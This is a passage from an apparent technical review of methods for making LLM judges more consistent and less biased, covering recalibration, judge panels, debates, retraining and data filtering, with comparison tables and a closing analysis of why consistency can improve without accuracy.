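Recalibration improves accuracy only when it moves the judge's confidence across one half. Suppose the judge has a confidence of 0.7 in the first answer on 1,000 pairs, but people prefer that answer on only 550 of them. Recalibration lowers the confidence to about 0.55, which is still above one half, so the judge picks the first answer every time and its accuracy stays at 55%. If people preferred the first answer on only 450 pairs, the recalibrated confidence of 0.45 would reverse the verdicts and raise accuracy from 45% to 55%.

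The paper tests the method on five datasets of 709 to 73,900 pairs each, using Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge. The table shows the median reduction in calibration error compared with the uncorrected judge. The other methods include averaging over both orders and a statistical correction for length.

| Type of bias | CaLLM | Best result from the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 64% | 36% |
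| Length | 60% | 22% |
| Model family | 46% | 31% |

Human labels can reveal a judge's constant preference for its own model family, which consistency checks miss, so the result for model family matters most here. Giving the algorithm information about which pairs involved the judge's family reduced the remaining error only slightly, probably because the embeddings already contained most of that information.

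Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average, and from about 63% to 69% on the largest dataset. Some of this gain may come from learning human tastes that the judge missed rather than from removing bias, since the algorithm sees how the two texts differ and which one people preferred. It can also learn human biases. If voters reward long answers regardless of quality, the corrected judge will too.

The method also needs many labels. The remaining position error was 2.8% on the largest dataset and 13.4% on the smallest. On RewardBench, where the uncorrected judge had little position bias, averaging over both orders did better than CaLLM until the researchers supplied the position groups. The paper defines bias in terms of averages over groups, which it distinguishes from consistency under swapping. A recalibrated judge may therefore still change its verdict on many individual pairs when their order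 is swapped, and its verdicts may still form cycles.

### Panels and debates

A panel of judges should help if its members make different mistakes. Feng and colleagues built two panels of three judges. The strong one combined Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and the weak one combined Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. The table compares each panel's pair instability with that of its best member.

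| Panel | Easy pairs, best member | Easy pairs, panel | Hard pairs, best member | Hard pairs, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.072 | 0.067 | 0.250 | 0.245 |
| Weak | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.415 | 0.400 |

The panels were more consistent than their best members, but only by 2% to 4% on hard pairs, and they needed three times as many calls. If the three strong judges agreed on the winner whenever their verdicts were stable, and their flips were independent, a majority vote could change only when at least two judges flipped on the same pair. That would happen on at most 19% of hard pairs, but the majority vote changed on 24.5%. The judges must therefore either flip on many of the same pairs or hold stable but opposite preferences.

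These tests measured only consistency. Averaging over a panel also reduces self-preference if the other members don't share it, but a small panel reduces it less. In the medical test by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own answers about three places higher than the other judges did. About one place of that would remain in a panel of Sol and two judges who agree with the outside average, and about 0.4 in the full panel of eight. If a second member comes from the same family, the remaining favour can be almost twice as large. Excluding judges from an answer's own family avoids this, but different answers then face different panels, and those judged by a stricter panel could be at a disadvantage.

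Debates did worse than panels. In ChatEval, several copies of one model take on roles such as critic or scientist and discuss the two answers before reaching a verdict. With three roles and two rounds, each verdict takes about six calls. For a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, pair instability rose from 0.129 to 0.334 on easy pairs and from 0.386 to 0.651 on hard pairs.

A larger Qwen model seemed to benefit from debate on hard pairs, where its instability fell from 0.649 to 0.518. But in SAGE's main test the same model's instability was 0.413 without debate, so the improvement may reflect an unusually poor baseline. Feng and colleagues also tried three other versions of the debate, with one round instead of two, different roles, or simultaneous instead of sequential arguments. All three were less consistent than a single judge.

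### Training the judge

Retraining takes work up front but adds no calls when the judge is in use. Feng and colleagues compared six existing judges trained on preference data against the general models they were built from. The table gives their results on SAGE's hard pairs. The last two columns show the changes needed to reach a ranking, not counting those that flips make unavoidable.

| Trained judge | Original model | Pair instability, original | Pair instability, trained | Changes beyond the flips, original | Changes beyond the flips, trained |
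|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.687 | 0.490 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| JudgeLRM-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.687 | 0.757 | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| M-Prometheus-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.815 | 0.528 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.815 | 0.643 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Prometheus-7B-v2 | Mistral-7B | 0.765 | 0.592 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.573 | 0.440 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

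Training reduced flips in five of the six cases, by 21% to 35%, but only two of the trained judges did better than coin flips, which would give a pair instability of 0.5. The original models were so unstable because of strong position bias, and training mostly weakened it. The results for contradictions between pairs are mixed. In some cases the increase may only reflect the larger number of stable verdicts, which can reveal contradictions that flips had hidden.

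Feng and colleagues attribute the weak results of the JudgeLRM models to human biases in their training data. The 3B version got worse, perhaps because a small model more easily learns quirks of the data.

Training can also target position bias directly. If every training pair appears in both orders, favouring one position no longer helps the judge match the labels. A stricter method rewards the judge only when it picks the better answer in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer then gets no reward, whereas it would get half the maximum if each verdict were rewarded separately. Neither method corrects biased labels.

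Wang, Zhang and colleagues changed the model's attention without retraining it, which removes order effects completely and makes a second call with the answers swapped unnecessary. The method requires access to the model's internals, so users of most commercial judges can't apply it. A judge that ignores order can also still prefer its own text or give intransitive verdicts.

### Filtering the training data

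A judge trained on another model's verdicts can inherit their contradictions. Yu and colleagues designed ELSPR to remove these before training:

1. A teacher model compares every pair of answers to a prompt in both orders, and the program records the wins as arrows.
2. The program finds the cyclic components and counts each answer's wins.
3. It reorders the answers within each component by number of wins. Answers with equal numbers are tied.
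4. It keeps only the verdicts that match the new order.

The teacher model was Qwen2.5-Max, and about 80% of its verdicts on answers from 14 models passed the filter. Yu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on all the verdicts and another on only those that passed, then tested both on answers from seven other models. The share of answers in cyclic components was 64.28% for the first copy and 50.50% for the second. Structural entropy, which is lower when the ranking is clearer, was 0.811 for the first and 0.723 for the second.

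Agreement with people rose by only 0.6 points. AlpacaEval has about 2,500 comparisons with human labels, so if the researchers used all of them, the gain is about 15 comparisons. A gain that small could be due to chance.

Some of the gain in consistency may come from reducing position bias rather than from removing cycles. When the teacher's verdict on a pair changes with the order in which the answers are shown, at least one of its two verdicts can't match the new ranking, so the filter discards at least half the verdicts on such pairs. Training on data with only those verdicts removed would separate the two effects.

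The published version of the study helps explain why accuracy barely changed. Yu and colleagues had people label a sample of the data. The annotators agreed with one another 34.4% of the time on the pairs the filter discarded and 52.6% of the time on those it kept. The model's verdicts matched human judgments on 51.2% of the discarded pairs and 80.6% of the kept pairs. The filter had mostly removed pairs on which people also disagreed, so a judge could learn little from them.

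### Why consistency can improve without accuracy

The table summarises the evidence for each method. All percentages compare the method with the same judge without it, unless the table says otherwise.

| Method | Fault addressed | Evidence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order swapping | Position bias | 17–44% fewer intransitive cases than with random order for GPT-4-Turbo, slightly more for GPT-3.5-Turbo | Ties, and biases that don't depend on order |
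| Written reasoning | Position bias | Stable pairs rose from 60% to 71%, but intransitive cases more than doubled | Cycles and ties between close answers |
| Self-written rubric | Shifting criteria | 16.1% less pair instability | Most of the flips |
| Combining probabilities before reading the verdict | Information lost in ties | Accuracy rose from 56.7% to 73.1% for a small judge and from 89.7% to 90.5% for GPT-4o | Errors that are the same in both orders |
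| TrustJudge | Intransitivity caused by ties | Sets with a violation fell from 15.22% to 4.40% | Stable errors; part of the gain needs no new information |
| DIAL | Position bias in rankings | Stable when only 5% of comparisons were in reverse order | Flips on single pairs, and biases that human votes don't correct |
| CaLLM | Position, length and family bias | Median error fell by 64%, 60% and 46% | Flips and cycles on single pairs, and biases in the human labels |
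| Panel of three judges | Errors of individual judges | 2–13% less pair instability than the best member | Shared errors and shared self-preference |
| Training on preference data | Mainly position bias | 21–35% less pair instability in five of six judges | Flip rates near or above chance in most cases |
| ELSPR | Intransitivity | Answers in cyclic components fell from 64.28% to 50.50% | Human agreement rose by only 0.6 points |

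Many of these methods act only on pairs where the judge contradicts itself. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 60% of pairs, wrong in both orders on 15%, and changes its verdict with the order on the other 25%. If each change counts as half right, its accuracy is 72.5%. Any rule that settles on one verdict for each pair in the 25% will reduce the flip rate to zero, but its effect on accuracy depends on how often it picks the better answer.

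| Rule for the unstable pairs | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as ties | 25% | 72.5% |
| Pick the answer that comes first alphabetically | 0% | 72.5% |
| Pick the better answer 80% of the time | 0% | 80.0% |
| Always pick the better answer | 0% | 85.0% |

The alphabetical rule ensures that the judge's verdict stays the same when the answers are swapped, but it doesn't improve the judge's assessment of quality. Adding up probabilities works better because they still contain information about quality. On the pairs that ELSPR discarded, the teacher's verdicts agreed with human judgments about half the time, so removing those pairs could make a judge more consistent without making it much more accurate.

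No rule in the table goes above 85%, because none of them corrects the verdicts on the 15% of pairs that the judge gets wrong in both orders. Self-preference and a bias toward long answers mostly affect those pairs. Correcting those verdicts requires information from outside the judge, such as human labels.
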